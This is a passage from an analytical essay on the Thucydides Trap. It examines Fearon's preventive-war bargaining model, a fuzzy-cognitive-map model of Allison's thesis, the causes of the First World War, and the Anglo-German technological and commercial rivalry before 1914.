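Even if a shift in power leaves one side dissatisfied or afraid, the two governments could still negotiate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that war destroys lives and wealth. Both sides would do better to agree on a division of territory or influence similar to the one a war would be likely to produce, and avoid those losses. An explanation of war between rational governments therefore has to show what prevents such a deal. Fearon accepts that irrational leaders and domestic politics also matter, but asks whether war could happen without them.

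Fearon's first answer is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, which is half of case 10 in the Belfer Center's list. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances of winning at about even if it attacked at once. The Japanese could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians would not have believed a mere claim of strength, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. A rising state may even fight to show that it is stronger than others think.

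But governments sometimes fight even when they understand each other fairly well. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in 1939, which grew more certain of what Hitler wanted and was unwilling to let him have it. Fearon's other answer, the commitment problem, covers cases like this. Both sides would prefer a bargain to war, but the bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep its word once it is stronger.

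Fearon's model has two states that divide something valuable in every period, which could be a year. The rising state proposes a division each time, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps everything from then on. With shares averaged over time, so that 1 stands for getting everything in every period, the declining state fights now if

*p*₁ − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p*₂ − *c*).

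Here *p*₁ is the declining state's chance of winning a war today, and *p*₂ is its lower chance after the shift. Its cost of war is *c*, on the same scale as the shares. The weight it puts on the future is *d*, a number between 0 and 1, which leaves a weight of 1 − *d* for the present period. (Fearon writes the condition using the rising state's chances and totals over time, but it is the same.)

The left side is the value of fighting now, which is the chance *p*₁ of winning everything minus the cost *c*. The right side is the best peace that the declining state can expect. In the present period, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize, which is worth 1 and counts for 1 − *d*. From the next period on, a war would be worth only *p*₂ − *c* to the declining state, so the rising state can offer only that much, knowing that its rival will accept. Nobody can force it to keep a promise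 made today to offer more. The future therefore adds *d*(*p*₂ − *c*), or zero if *c* is larger than *p*₂, because a share cannot be negative.

The table shows some examples with *d* = 0.9.

| Example | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *c* | War now | Best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.28 | War |
| Small shift | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.505 | Peace |
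| Large shift, ruinous war | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.10 | Peace |
| Large shift, no overtaking | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.55 | War |
| Small shift, overtaking | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.442 | Peace |

In the first example, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.50 to the declining state. Peace is worth 0.1 for the present period plus 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.18 for the future, or 0.28 in total, so the state fights. If its chances fall only to 0.55 instead of 0.3, peace is worth 0.505, slightly more than war, so it does not fight. If the losses from war are 0.7 instead of 0.1, war is worth −0.1, and the state prefers peace even on poor terms.

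### Size, speed and cost

In this model, war depends on how far the declining state's chances of victory fall before the two sides can bargain again, not on whether the rising state overtakes it. If parity means even odds of victory, the declining state in the fourth example attacks even though its rival would never have caught up. In the fifth example, peace holds even though the rising state overtakes the declining one.

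Speed matters for the same reason. If the fall from 0.60 to 0.30 in the first example were spread over six periods, at 0.05 each, the rising state could avoid the war by offering a deal that the declining state would accept at every step. It would have to give its rival 95% of the prize in the first period and 70% in the sixth, before cutting the rival's share to 20% for good.

The cost of war has a less straightforward effect, because *c* appears on both sides of the condition. A higher cost makes war less attractive today, but it also weakens the declining state's threat to fight later, so that state can expect less from peace. In the first example, its decision changes only when *c* reaches 0.5, half of everything at stake. This threshold depends on which state keeps the savings from avoiding war. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the proposals and keeps the savings. In Powell's,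 the declining state does, and with the same odds and the same weight on the future, peace holds once war would destroy about a fifth of the prize. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period exceeds what the two sides together would save by avoiding war. He finds the same mechanism where striking first brings a large advantage, and where the disputed thing is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights.

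Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects its rival to attack later. Neither state in the model is resentful, mistaken or bent on conquest, so the explanation doesn't depend on the dissatisfied challenger of power transition theory. The rising state also has a reason to limit or share its new strength, since doing so may prevent an attack. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of compensation, in which states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too.

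The model shows how a shift in power could lead to war, but not how often it does. Monteiro and Debs call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". China's rise has been fast by historical standards, but measured by purchasing power, its output gained on America's by less than three percentage points a year between 1980 and 2014, which left plenty of time to renegotiate. A technology that changed the military balance within months would be more dangerous. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence.

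Fearon himself doubts that the preventive motive is usually enough to cause war. He thinks German leaders' fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war in 1914 but was not enough on its own. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that Fearon's model does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In it, the winner takes everything, so no promises remain to be broken. But many real wars end in a negotiated settlement, which the stronger side could also break.

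### Allison's account as a causal network

Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Beyond DAGs*, turned Allison's account into a computer model. They used a fuzzy cognitive map, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects. Each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1 that represents how strongly the cause promotes or suppresses the effect. They drew 17 factors from *Destined for War*, including fear, each side's military posture, public resentment, alliances, nuclear weapons and war itself. They justified the arrows mainly with quotations from the book and estimated the weights from Allison's discussion.

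Fear, a sense of entitlement and clashing national interests each push towards war with a weight of 0.3. Nuclear weapons and geographical distance each push against it with a weight of 0.2, and a shared culture with 0.1. Some factors influence each other in loops. For example, military build-ups increase fear, which leads to further build-ups.

To run the model, Osoba and Kosko switched some factors on and let the effects spread step by step until the pattern settled. One scenario combined a strong American military posture, a rising Chinese economy and a resentful American public with economic interdependence, nuclear deterrence and good diplomatic channels. It ended in war after four steps. Adding a shared culture prevented the war, as did removing either the American military posture or China's economic dominance. When they tried every possible scenario, about 80% ended in war.

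That figure's resemblance to Allison's 75% is meaningless. Osoba and Kosko warn repeatedly that their figure isn't a probability, because they counted all scenarios as equally likely, and the scenarios clearly aren't. They also replaced each weight with 1 or −1 to check whether the result depended on their choice of weights. The share of peaceful scenarios fell from 19.3% to 14.7%, so the exact weights matter little.

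The network's results depend heavily on its arrows, which come from Allison. Leaving aside the tendency of a war to continue once it has begun, the weights pushing directly towards war add up to 1.24 and those pushing against it to 0.5, so a network built like this will usually end in war. The exercise shows that Allison's claims fit together and lead to his conclusion. Osoba and Kosko did not test the network against the sixteen rivalries or any others, so it cannot show that the claims are true. A network based on a book with the opposite view could be just as consistent and usually end in peace.

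Writing the account out this way shows that none of its 17 factors is the size or speed of the shift in power, even though the outcome depends on these in Fearon's and Powell's models. American and Chinese economic dominance both feed into clashing interests with a weight of 0.65, so in this account a United States far ahead of China pushes towards war as hard as a China that is catching up.

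## Did Germany's rise against Britain cause the war of 1914?

Allison thinks Germany's rise did much to cause the war. His account of the case, published by the Belfer Center, concludes that among the war's many causes "none was as destructive as Thucydides's Trap". That claim depends on whom the governments of 1914 feared and whether that fear led them to fight, so counting other rivalries cannot confirm or refute it.

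### Allison's case

Allison begins with industry, writing that Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8% to 14.8% between 1860 and 1913, while Britain's fell from 19.9% to 13.6%. Before unification the German states made half as much steel as Britain, and by 1914 Germany made twice as much. Nye (2014), in *Inevitability and War*, puts Britain's share of world manufacturing in 1914 lower, at 10%, and writes that German heavy industry had overtaken Britain's in the 1890s. The shift was large on either set of figures, but it was slow, with Germany gaining on Britain by about 0.3 percentage points a year on Allison's.

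Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who united Germany, had collected some colonies without much enthusiasm. Wilhelm II dismissed him in 1890 and set out to make the country a "World Power", for which he needed a fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz planned one that, according to Nye, would be the second largest in the world. Tirpitz hoped it would make Britain treat Germany with more respect. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that leaders of the time often saw arms build-ups both as threats and as opportunities to intimidate or outmanoeuvre their rivals.

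The German fleet alarmed the British. In 1902 the Earl of Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, wrote that the German navy was "carefully built up from the point of view of war with us". Allison follows the historian Margaret MacMillan in arguing that the Germans had hoped the naval race would force Britain to be friendly, but that it persuaded Britain to outbuild them and move closer to France and Russia. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. The Germans felt encircled and drew closer to Austria-Hungary, their one dependable ally. When Germany threatened to crush France in 1914, Britain faced the prospect of a single power controlling the coast opposite its own, and it went to war.

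Selborne's views support Allison's argument less than they first appear to. In 1901, a year before his warning about Germany, he wrote that the Americans could easily afford to build a navy as large as Britain's and then a larger one, and that he would never quarrel with them if he could possibly avoid it. American output had already overtaken Britain's, and the tonnage of the US Navy nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910. Yet the Admiralty quietly left out the United States when it calculated how many battleships Britain needed to match its next two competitors combined.

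The same minister therefore drew opposite conclusions about two growing navies. The Belfer Center attributes this to the Admiralty having more pressing threats closer to home. That is sensible, but it means distance and suspected hostility decided which rising power the British would fear.

### What Crowe and Sanderson disagreed about

Crowe's (1907) *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* is the fullest official statement of this suspicion. Crowe insisted that the agreement of 1904 was a friendly settlement of old quarrels with France and had no anti-German purpose. In 1905 the German government tried to break it up by threatening France over Morocco. The attempt failed, and it turned the settlement into common resistance to Germany. If Crowe was right, German diplomacy pushed Britain towards France at least as much as German battleships did.

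Crowe then considered what the Germans were trying to achieve. They might be aiming to dominate Europe and eventually the world, which would explain why they persisted in building a fleet. But he objected that a government with such a plan would have kept the British in good humour until it was ready to strike, and the Germans had spent twenty years antagonising Britain. Alternatively, they might have no grand design and be extending their trade and influence in a rather muddled way. Crowe decided that Britain did not need to choose between these explanations. Muddled expansion could turn into deliberate conquest at any stage, and a Germany supreme on land and at sea would be just as dangerous if it had reached that position without planning to.

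Kissinger and Allison rely on this part of the memorandum, where Crowe clearly sets out the view that capability matters more than intention. But Crowe devoted much more space to German conduct, including quarrels over Africa, Samoa and China, and attributed the antagonism to Germany's "entirely one-sided aggressiveness". He did not object to peaceful German growth, but he complained that Britain had kept giving way to a government whose behaviour he compared to that of a "professional blackmailer". As Classics of Strategy notes in its introduction to the text, he wanted firmness instead of accommodation.

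Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the Foreign Office's senior official, replied that Crowe's history was unfair to the Germans. He thought they drove hard bargains and took offence quickly but had often had reasonable grounds for complaint. He suggested that the empire must look to a foreigner reading British newspapers like a giant sprawled across the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without making it scream. Crowe covered the reply in counter-comments. The Spectator (1928) reviewed the volume in which the British government published the exchange, and described these documents as perhaps its most interesting for anyone studying the war's underlying causes.

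Sanderson's version supports Allison's argument better than Crowe's does. If German demands were ordinary and British officials still saw them as menacing, Germany's new strength may well have influenced how they judged its behaviour. But if Crowe's catalogue was accurate, Britain was reacting largely to what Germany did, and a rising power that behaved better might have caused less alarm.

### Britain wins the naval race

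In the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, Jack Levy writes that the Anglo-German naval rivalry was "basically over by 1911–12", after which Germany turned back to the European continent and reached a détente with Britain. He accepts that the tensions left by the naval race had consequences, but considers them secondary to the competition between the continental powers. He therefore thinks Allison mischaracterizes the war as an Anglo-German struggle.

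Nye also says that the race ended in 1912 and that Britain had won it. He describes relations as improving unevenly. In 1910 the new German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, sought a détente, and the British implied that they would stay neutral in a European war if Germany limited its navy. In 1911 the Germans sent a gunboat to Agadir in Morocco, and Britain prepared its fleet. In 1912 the British minister Lord Haldane went to Berlin for talks. Nye says they resolved a number of issues, but they did not produce a naval agreement. In June 1914 four British dreadnoughts paid a state visit to the German naval base at Kiel. British and German sailors were walking along the quay together when they heard that a Serbian nationalist had shot the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo. Nye points out that Britain would not have left four of its best ships in an enemy harbour if it had expected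 war.

Despite the détente, Britain gave Germany no promise of neutrality and kept its understandings with France and Russia, so the alignments that Allison traces to the naval race outlasted the race. Even so, the timing fits his argument poorly, because British alarm about the fleet peaked between about 1902 and 1909, while the two countries were at peace, and had subsided by the time they went to war.

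Britain also chose not to attack the German fleet in its early years, when it was most vulnerable. Bülow had warned the Kaiser of this danger, comparing the fleet to the unfinished walls of Athens. Admiral John Fisher, who became the Royal Navy's professional head in 1904 and later introduced the dreadnought, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should "Copenhagen" the German fleet, meaning destroy it in port without warning. (British forces had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to keep the Danish fleet out of Napoleon's hands.) The king reportedly told Fisher he must be mad, and no government took up the idea. The Germans still took the danger seriously, and according to Crowe, they had prepared to protect their ships from a British attack as early as 1896, during a quarrel over South Africa.

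Britain's restraint is consistent with theories of preventive war. Sinking the German ships would have left German industry and the German army intact, and Britain could stay ahead more cheaply by outbuilding its rival. Britain's chance of winning at sea was not about to collapse, so it had little to gain from fighting early. Britain, the ruling power in Allison's closest historical match, was frightened for most of a decade and responded by building ships and settling disputes with other rivals.

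### Germany's fear of Russia

Russia was a more immediate worry for German leaders in 1914 than the Royal Navy. Levy writes that they saw its rising power as the main threat. He also reports Steve Chan's view that Germany wanted to dominate the continent more than to displace Britain, and that it acted for preventive reasons. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) disagree about a great deal in *New Light on 1914?*, but much of their debate is also about Russia. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's sense is that by 1914 Russia had replaced Britain as Germany's main enemy and that the Germans had shifted their attention from the navy to the army.

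The Belfer Center describes the growth in Russian military power that worried German leaders. By about 1910 Russia had recovered from its defeat by Japan and the revolution that followed. In 1913 it announced a "grand program" to expand its army, and observers expected Russian troops to outnumber German ones by three to one in 1917. France was meanwhile paying for railways that would let Russia mobilise in two weeks.

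Russia's growth was so dangerous to Germany because of the alliance between Russia and France. Levy stresses that German leaders feared a war on two fronts, not a war against Russia alone. Their answer was the Schlieffen Plan, under which most of the army would attack France while Russia was still assembling its troops, then turn east once France had fallen. The plan assumed that Russia would need six weeks. If it needed only two, a large Russian army would be at Germany's eastern border a month early, while most German troops were still in France.

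Nye's figures differ in detail but show the same trend. He writes that in the 1890s the Russians would have needed two or three months to bring all their troops to the German front. By 1910 they needed eighteen days, and by 1916 the Germans would have had no margin left. This change was much faster than Germany's overtaking of Britain in manufacturing. In 1914, Germany's only plan for a two-front war might have been two or three years from failing, and no promise the Russians made then could have bound them once their new army was ready.

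Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, said in 1914 that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies but that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with them. Bethmann Hollweg admitted in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and said that the army's warnings had strongly influenced German policy. He was speaking after more than three years of slaughter, when he had good reason to share the blame with the generals. But his secretary, Kurt Riezler, recorded similar fears in his diary in early July 1914. "The future belongs to Russia, which grows and grows", he wrote, summarising the chancellor's mood. (Historians have questioned whether Riezler later reworked his entries for that month.)

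Allison casts Germany as the rising power in his comparison with Britain, but on this account its leaders acted in July 1914 out of fear that their country was declining. These descriptions can both be true, because German industry was still growing impressively while the country's military position was getting worse.

Russia was the rising state in this second relationship, and it had good reason to avoid a crisis until its army was ready. The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks the Russians did want to avoid one. Levy, however, describes their conduct before the war as relatively uncompromising, and notes that concern for its reputation and its allies can make a rising power stubborn even when it would gain by waiting.

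### Did German leaders want a general war?

Trachtenberg and Copeland agree that German leaders feared Russia's growth, but disagree about how much that fear shaped their decisions. Copeland sets out the dispute by ranking five possible outcomes of the crisis, from the one German leaders most wanted (1) to the one they least wanted (5).

| Outcome | Trachtenberg's view, as Copeland reads it | Copeland's view |
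|---|---|---|
| War confined to the Balkans | 1 | 2 |
| Negotiated settlement | 2 | 3 |
| No change | 3 | 4 |
| Continental war with Austria's support | 4 | 1 |
| Continental war without Austria's support | 5 | 5 |

Trachtenberg argues that the Germans wanted Austria-Hungary to defeat Serbia and accepted the risk of a wider war, though they would have preferred to avoid one. Copeland argues that they wanted the wider war, provided that Austria-Hungary fought beside them and Russia was blamed for it.

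Copeland's best evidence is that German policy changed. During the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, Russia and Austria-Hungary mobilised on their common border, and Germany urged the Austrians to hold back. Moltke told his Austrian counterpart that a European war must come sooner or later, but that the aggression "must come from the Slavs". Copeland argues that Germany still needed time to complete its military build-up and the Kiel Canal. In July 1914, when Germany was ready, it urged the Austrians on. It declared war on Russia on 1 August, while a negotiated settlement was still possible.

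Copeland also relies on a remark from Riezler's diary for 8 July. If war with Russia did not come, Bethmann Hollweg said, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting France and Russia. Copeland takes "still" to mean that a war confined to the Balkans was only second best, but one word in a disputed diary is weak evidence for that reading.

Trachtenberg cites evidence that in early July German leaders thought a local war was a real possibility. At a meeting on 5 July, the general view was that Russia would stay out if Austria-Hungary moved quickly. Nye agrees, noting that the Kaiser and senior officials went ahead with their holidays so as not to alarm the other powers. He denies that Germany's key leaders were planning a preventive war, although he accepts that some preferred a war in 1914 to one later. The early weeks of the crisis seem to fit Trachtenberg's ranking better, and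 Germany's haste at the end fits Copeland's.

Some people outside Germany thought this way too. On 30 July Édouard de Castelnau, one of France's most senior generals, wrote that "from a strategic point of view we would never find a better occasion". Trachtenberg uses such remarks to argue that preventive thinking does not make Germany uniquely responsible for the war. Copeland replies that the French and Russians would have preferred peace, and wanted to fight in 1914 only because they thought a German attack was coming and did not want to face it separately.

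The historian Stephen Schuker, the third participant in the debate, doubts that Germany faced any threat. He points out that its leaders had no intelligence showing that a stronger Russia would turn hostile, and he refuses to call a war preventive when the danger is so hypothetical. Robert Jervis, who introduces the exchange, finds the German fears reasonable. Because a mistaken fear can start a war as easily as a justified one, this disagreement matters more for judging Germany's guilt than for judging Allison's theory.

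### What Allison's defenders can say

The rivalry with Britain is still relevant despite Russia's importance. The Belfer Center quotes Paul Kennedy, a historian of that rivalry, who argues that Britain went to war to preserve the status quo while Germany was taking steps to alter it. He calls their wartime struggle "but a continuation" of one that had been going on for fifteen or twenty years. But he limits this point to the British and German governments, and why those two fought each other is a narrower question than why a European war broke out.

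In his master's thesis, *Taking Strategic Interactions Seriously*, Henripin (2007) models a shift in power as a contest over the international order in which neither side is sure how far the other, or even its own future leaders, would go in using force. He applies the model to 1871–1914 and concludes that the war fundamentally resulted from a German challenge to the British-led order. That may describe German ambitions in the 1890s quite well, but Trachtenberg finds little evidence that such ambitions guided German decisions in July 1914.

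Levy himself offers a defence that is probably better. For centuries the British had tried to keep any one state from dominating the continent, because that state could have used Europe's resources to challenge Britain's position in the wider world. A German victory over France and Russia would have threatened Britain even if the Germans had not fought for that purpose. The Germans also had Britain in mind. On 30 July the Kaiser scrawled on a dispatch that England was reaping the success of its "anti-German world-policy" and twisting the noose around Germany. He wrote this in a panic as the crisis slipped out of his control, so it is better evidence of his resentment than of his original reasons for backing Austria-Hungary.

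*Comity, Rivalry, and the Real Drivers of War* (Bellin, 2025) defends Allison by arguing against the rival explanation that ideology caused the war. Britain and Germany both had elected legislatures, independent courts and strong trade unions, and their governments consulted each other about warship construction. Bellin concludes that anxiety about power overcame all they had in common. He is persuasive about ideology, but the anxieties he describes include fear of the future and of losing allies, and these were at least as strong between Germany and Russia as between Germany and Britain.

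### One trap or two?

Allison also considers Russia. In its summary of the case, the Belfer Center argues that the Anglo-German trap became "interlocked" in 1914 with a second one, between Germany and a rising Russia. Germany's fear of Russia led it to declare war on Russia and France, and its threat to France then brought in Britain. This is a sound description of how the war spread, but Levy complains that the discussion of Russia in *Destined for War* takes up a few pages at the end of the chapter and reads like a last-minute addition, as if a reviewer had asked for it.

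It also fits badly with the way the Center classifies the case. The Center names Britain as the ruling power and lists land power in Europe as one of the contested domains. But its summary also describes Germany after unification as the leading military and economic power on the continent, so on land Germany was already the ruling power and Russia was the challenger.

If a theory can add a second trap when the first doesn't explain enough, it risks fitting any war. Europe had six great powers in 1914, which makes fifteen pairs. If each pair had an independent one-in-ten chance of a serious shift in power in any given decade, at least one pair would experience such a shift in about 79% of decades. The chances are not really independent, since Russia's growth changed its position against all five others at once, but anyone looking back from a war among several great powers will still usually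 find a pair whose relative strength had been changing.

Evidence for Allison's second trap, Germany's fear of a rising Russia, is easy to find. German officials discussed this fear openly at the time, and historians who reject Allison's thesis also treat it as a major cause of the war. The second trap is therefore good evidence that fear of decline can push a government towards war, but it does not explain why similar shifts in power had such different effects. Russia's growth frightened the Germans but made Russia a more valuable ally for the French. The British had their own quarrels with Russia in Asia and settled them by treaty in 1907. Nye adds a third fear, Austria-Hungary's fear that Slavic nationalism would break up the empire from within. That threat hardly resembles a rising power overtaking a ruling one.

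To make the thesis testable, Allison would have to specify in advance which pairs of states count and when a shift in power between them should produce a war instead of an alliance or a settlement. Without such a rule, the second trap supports the general idea that shifts in power are dangerous but weakens the specific claim about Britain and Germany, because the frightened established power that chose to fight in July 1914 was Germany.

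### What if there had been no naval race?

If the German parliament had refused to pay for Tirpitz's fleet in 1898, much of what led to a continental war would still have been in place. France and Russia had been allies since 1894, before the naval race began. Austria-Hungary would still have feared Serbia, and Russia's new army and railways would still have threatened Germany's war plan.

The naval race did make things worse indirectly. Germany spent money on battleships instead of soldiers, and a larger army might have made it less afraid of Russia. Trachtenberg cites the historian Niall Ferguson's finding that Germany was spending only 3.5% of its national income on its armed forces on the eve of the war, and that political rather than economic obstacles stopped it from spending more. Without a hostile fleet across the North Sea, Britain might also have been in less of a hurry to settle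 with Russia, and Germany might have felt less encircled. The risk of a continental war would therefore probably have been somewhat lower without the race, but not low enough to make one unlikely.

The German naval build-up had more to do with Britain's entry into the war than with the war's outbreak. In 1912 the British concentrated their battleships in home waters to face the German fleet, while the French concentrated theirs in the Mediterranean. This left France's northern coast exposed, and on 2 August 1914 the British cabinet promised to defend it. Britain would have had no such obligation without the German fleet. The cabinet was already badly divided. Nye writes that the invasion of Belgium allowed the ministers who favoured war to win over reluctant colleagues, and that Britain might have stayed out if Germany had not invaded.

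The Germans would have invaded Belgium anyway, because their plan for defeating France required it. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, would still have feared German control of the continent. Nye considers that fear the main reason Grey and the Foreign Office wanted to fight. Britain would probably have joined eventually, but with more hesitation and perhaps too late to save France. Nye thinks Germany might well have won if the small British army had not been there at the start. The Anglo-German rivalry therefore helps to explain why a continental war became longer and wider more than why it began.

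E-International Relations' *Managing China's Rise* considers a different counterfactual, in which the naval race still happens but Britain makes its intentions clear. In the Agadir crisis of 1911, Britain plainly warned Germany, which backed down. In 1914 Grey, facing a divided cabinet and a crisis over Ireland, sent mixed signals. The essay argues that clear British support for France and Russia from 1912 onwards would have convinced the Germans that a war in 1914 was as hopeless as the later war they feared. If so, the same balance of power could have led to either war or peace, depending on what the British government said.

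Some evidence counts against this. On the night of 30–31 July, Moltke predicted that the conflict would become a world war "in which England also will take a hand", but he had been pressing for war anyway. A British warning would have had to sway the civilian leaders, who were more hopeful that Britain would stay out. The essay also concedes that a firm promise might have emboldened France and Russia.

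Nye considers what might have happened if no crisis had arisen until 1916. By then Russia could have mobilised too quickly for the Schlieffen Plan to work, and Germany might have been more careful about backing Austria-Hungary. It might also have come to terms with Britain, or planned to fight only in the east. Russia's growth made war more likely in 1914 because Russia was not yet strong enough to deter Germany, though it might have been after two more years.

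## Who won the technological rivalry between Britain and Germany?

Germany won most of the new industries that depended on science, above all chemicals. By 1914 it had also overtaken Britain in steel and in manufacturing as a whole. But German output per person was still only about three-quarters of the British level, while the United States had passed Britain on that measure. Germany therefore led in invention, but the United States gained the economic lead, and the war began over other issues. This differs from what people often assume when they apply the trap to technology, which is that the country with the best inventions gains the economic lead and that this shift brings the danger of war.

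### Synthetic dyes

The synthetic dye industry began in London. In 1856 William Henry Perkin, an eighteen-year-old student at the Royal College of Chemistry, was trying to make quinine, a malaria drug, and produced a purple dye instead. Within a year or so he opened a factory with his father and brother. His teacher, the German chemist August Wilhelm Hofmann, predicted that Britain would soon be the world's greatest dye producer.

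Murmann (2002), in *The Coevolution of Industries and National Institutions*, shows why it was sensible to forecast that Britain would lead the dye industry. The raw material was coal tar, and British gasworks had so much of it that German dye makers imported it from them. The main customers were textile mills, and in 1852 Britain had 23 times as much cotton-spinning capacity as Germany. Yet German firms held about half of the world dye market by 1870 and about 85% just before the First World War. By then Britain's share had fallen to 3.1%, behind Switzerland's 6.2%.

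Murmann attributes Germany's success mainly to a surplus of chemists. After Napoleon's conquests, many German rulers wanted healthier recruits and spent more on medical and pharmaceutical training, which required students to learn chemistry. Justus von Liebig then developed a course in which students did original research. Universities were soon training more chemists than they could employ, and many went into industry. Some worked for British dye makers first and took what they learned back to Germany. Hofmann also left, for a large new laboratory in Berlin, in 1865.

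Germany had more firms as well as more chemists. Murmann counts 116 firms that entered the industry there before 1914, against 47 in Britain. Slightly more than three-quarters failed in each country, so German firms were no more likely to survive than British ones. German firms began by copying British and French dyes, which was easier because Germany had no effective patent protection until 1877. (In France, by contrast, one company obtained a patent so broad that at least seven others moved production to Switzerland.) After 1877 the larger German firms set up research laboratories, among the first in any industry, and by 1900 they dominated the invention of new dyes as well.

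### Universities, steel and electrical goods

In *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020) reports that German universities had 25,000 science and technology students in 1910, while British universities had 3,000. Governments paid for much of this difference. According to Murmann, Prussia alone gave its universities £476,000 a year at the end of the nineteenth century, while the British government gave £26,000. Germany's share of US patents taken out by foreigners rose from 18.7% to 34.0% between 1883 and 1913, while Britain's fell from 34.6% to 23.3%.

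By about 1901, German industrial workers had become more productive than British ones. Crafts finds a marked German advantage in iron and steel, chemicals, cement and non-ferrous metals, and a British advantage in the other branches of manufacturing that historians can measure. Germany had also come to specialise in exporting chemicals and electrical goods, while Britain still relied on older products, especially textiles. Britain remained the larger exporter of manufactures, though its share of the world total fell from 33.2% in 1899 to 30.2% in 1913, while Germany's rose from 22.4% to 26.6%.

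Some of Britain's apparent backwardness made commercial sense. British steelmakers were slow to adopt the basic process, which suited iron ore containing phosphorus, but Crafts accepts later research showing that they were right to wait. He does think, however, that public support for research and technical education was too small for industries that increasingly depended on science.

### "Made in Germany"

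British manufacturers had complained since the 1850s that German firms put British marks on inferior goods. In 1887 Parliament passed the Merchandise Marks Act, which required many imports to be marked with their country of origin and let customs officers seize goods with misleading marks. In 1911 a minister reminded the House of Commons that the Act did not require a mark of origin in all cases (Hansard, 1911).

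The journalist Ernest Edwin Williams turned the phrase "Made in Germany" into a slogan with his 1896 book of that name. He warned that Germany had entered into a "deliberate and deadly rivalry" with Britain. He wrote that young Germans had wormed their way into English firms and carried off their manufacturing secrets. He also blamed Germany's tariffs, cheap state railways, energetic consuls and better technical education, as well as English strikes. The book went through six editions within the year. That December, the Cobden Club published a free-trade reply, *Are we Ruined by the Germans?*, which included a chapter called "Picturesque Exaggerations" and another on Germany as one of Britain's best customers.

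Williams thought the Act had backfired, because a colonial merchant who ordered goods from England and found them stamped "Made in Germany" would learn where to buy them more cheaply. Sir Howard Vincent, a Sheffield MP, was still raising this complaint in 1904, when he asked the government to replace the words with "Made Abroad" (Hansard, 1904). Harvey (2021) tested the point with trade statistics in *'Hidden' British Protectionism*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics. He found no evidence that the Act slowed German exports to Britain, but strong evidence that it damaged Britain's trade in re-exporting foreign goods and encouraged Britain's colonies to buy directly from its rivals.

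The free-traders seem to have been closer to the truth about how large the danger was. Crafts cites an estimate that German industrialisation had cost Britain no more than 0.2% of its national income by 1913. The method was crude and nobody has repeated it, but the true cost would have to be many times larger to justify Williams's alarm. The alarm may still have had political effects. Harvey notes that Gustav Stresemann, a later German chancellor, dated the worsening of relations with Britain from the Act of 1887, although he was looking back after Germany had lost the war.

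### Radio, railways and tariffs

In *Beijing's Bismarckian Ghosts*, Brunnermeier, Doshi and James (2018) argue that Britain and Germany competed with much subtler tools than tariffs, as China and the United States do now. Radio is their best example. Britain already had about 60% of the world's undersea cables when Guglielmo Marconi, with the Royal Navy's support, built a network that dominated early radio. Marconi's operators refused to exchange messages with anyone using another company's equipment, so a German shipping line that bought German sets risked cutting itself off from his network.

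The Kaiser's government paid German engineers to copy Marconi's designs. It then made two electrical companies, Siemens & Halske and AEG, merge their radio businesses into a national champion, Telefunken. It banned Marconi's equipment in some cases, and Telefunken looked for customers in South America and Africa. None of this ended Marconi's dominance of the radio market. Germany succeeded only when it brought the great powers together at a conference that outlawed refusing to connect with rivals' radio systems. The British and German companies then shared the market.

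Brunnermeier and colleagues draw similar parallels for other tools of competition.

| Tool | Britain and Germany | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Telefunken against Marconi | State backing for Chinese 5G and network equipment |
| Acquiring technology | Alfred Krupp's visits to British ironworks in disguise | Research centres in Silicon Valley, recruitment of expatriates, hacking |
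| Finance | German trade credit as an alternative to London's | Alternatives to the dollar and to SWIFT, the interbank payments network |
| Infrastructure | A railway from Berlin to Baghdad, beyond the reach of the British navy | The Belt and Road programme of railways, pipelines and ports |
| Tariffs | Joseph Chamberlain's campaign for protection from 1903 | Donald Trump's tariffs of 2018 |

Brunnermeier and colleagues conclude that the United States should work with allies on common rules and standards instead of imposing tariffs on both friends and rivals. The story of Marconi and Telefunken supports this advice well, but the history of tariffs supports it less clearly, because Britain did not impose Chamberlain's tariffs before the war. Voters heavily defeated his side in 1906, and Britain became seriously protectionist only in 1932, under his son Neville. The harm they describe, in which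 smaller European countries turned to Germany for trade, happened in the 1930s.

Their picture of a free-trading Britain facing a protectionist Germany also needs qualifying. Crafts gives average tariffs on manufactured imports in 1913 of 13% for Germany and 44% for the United States. Another estimate puts the German figure at only 5%, with 12% on farm goods. If protection was unfair, the United States was a much worse offender than Germany, yet British governments went out of their way to stay on good terms with it. Brunnermeier and colleagues credit German banks with coordinating industry, but Crafts does not find that the banks made much difference to the firms they worked with. The German state's most useful contribution was probably its spending on universities.

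### Why the United States gained the economic lead
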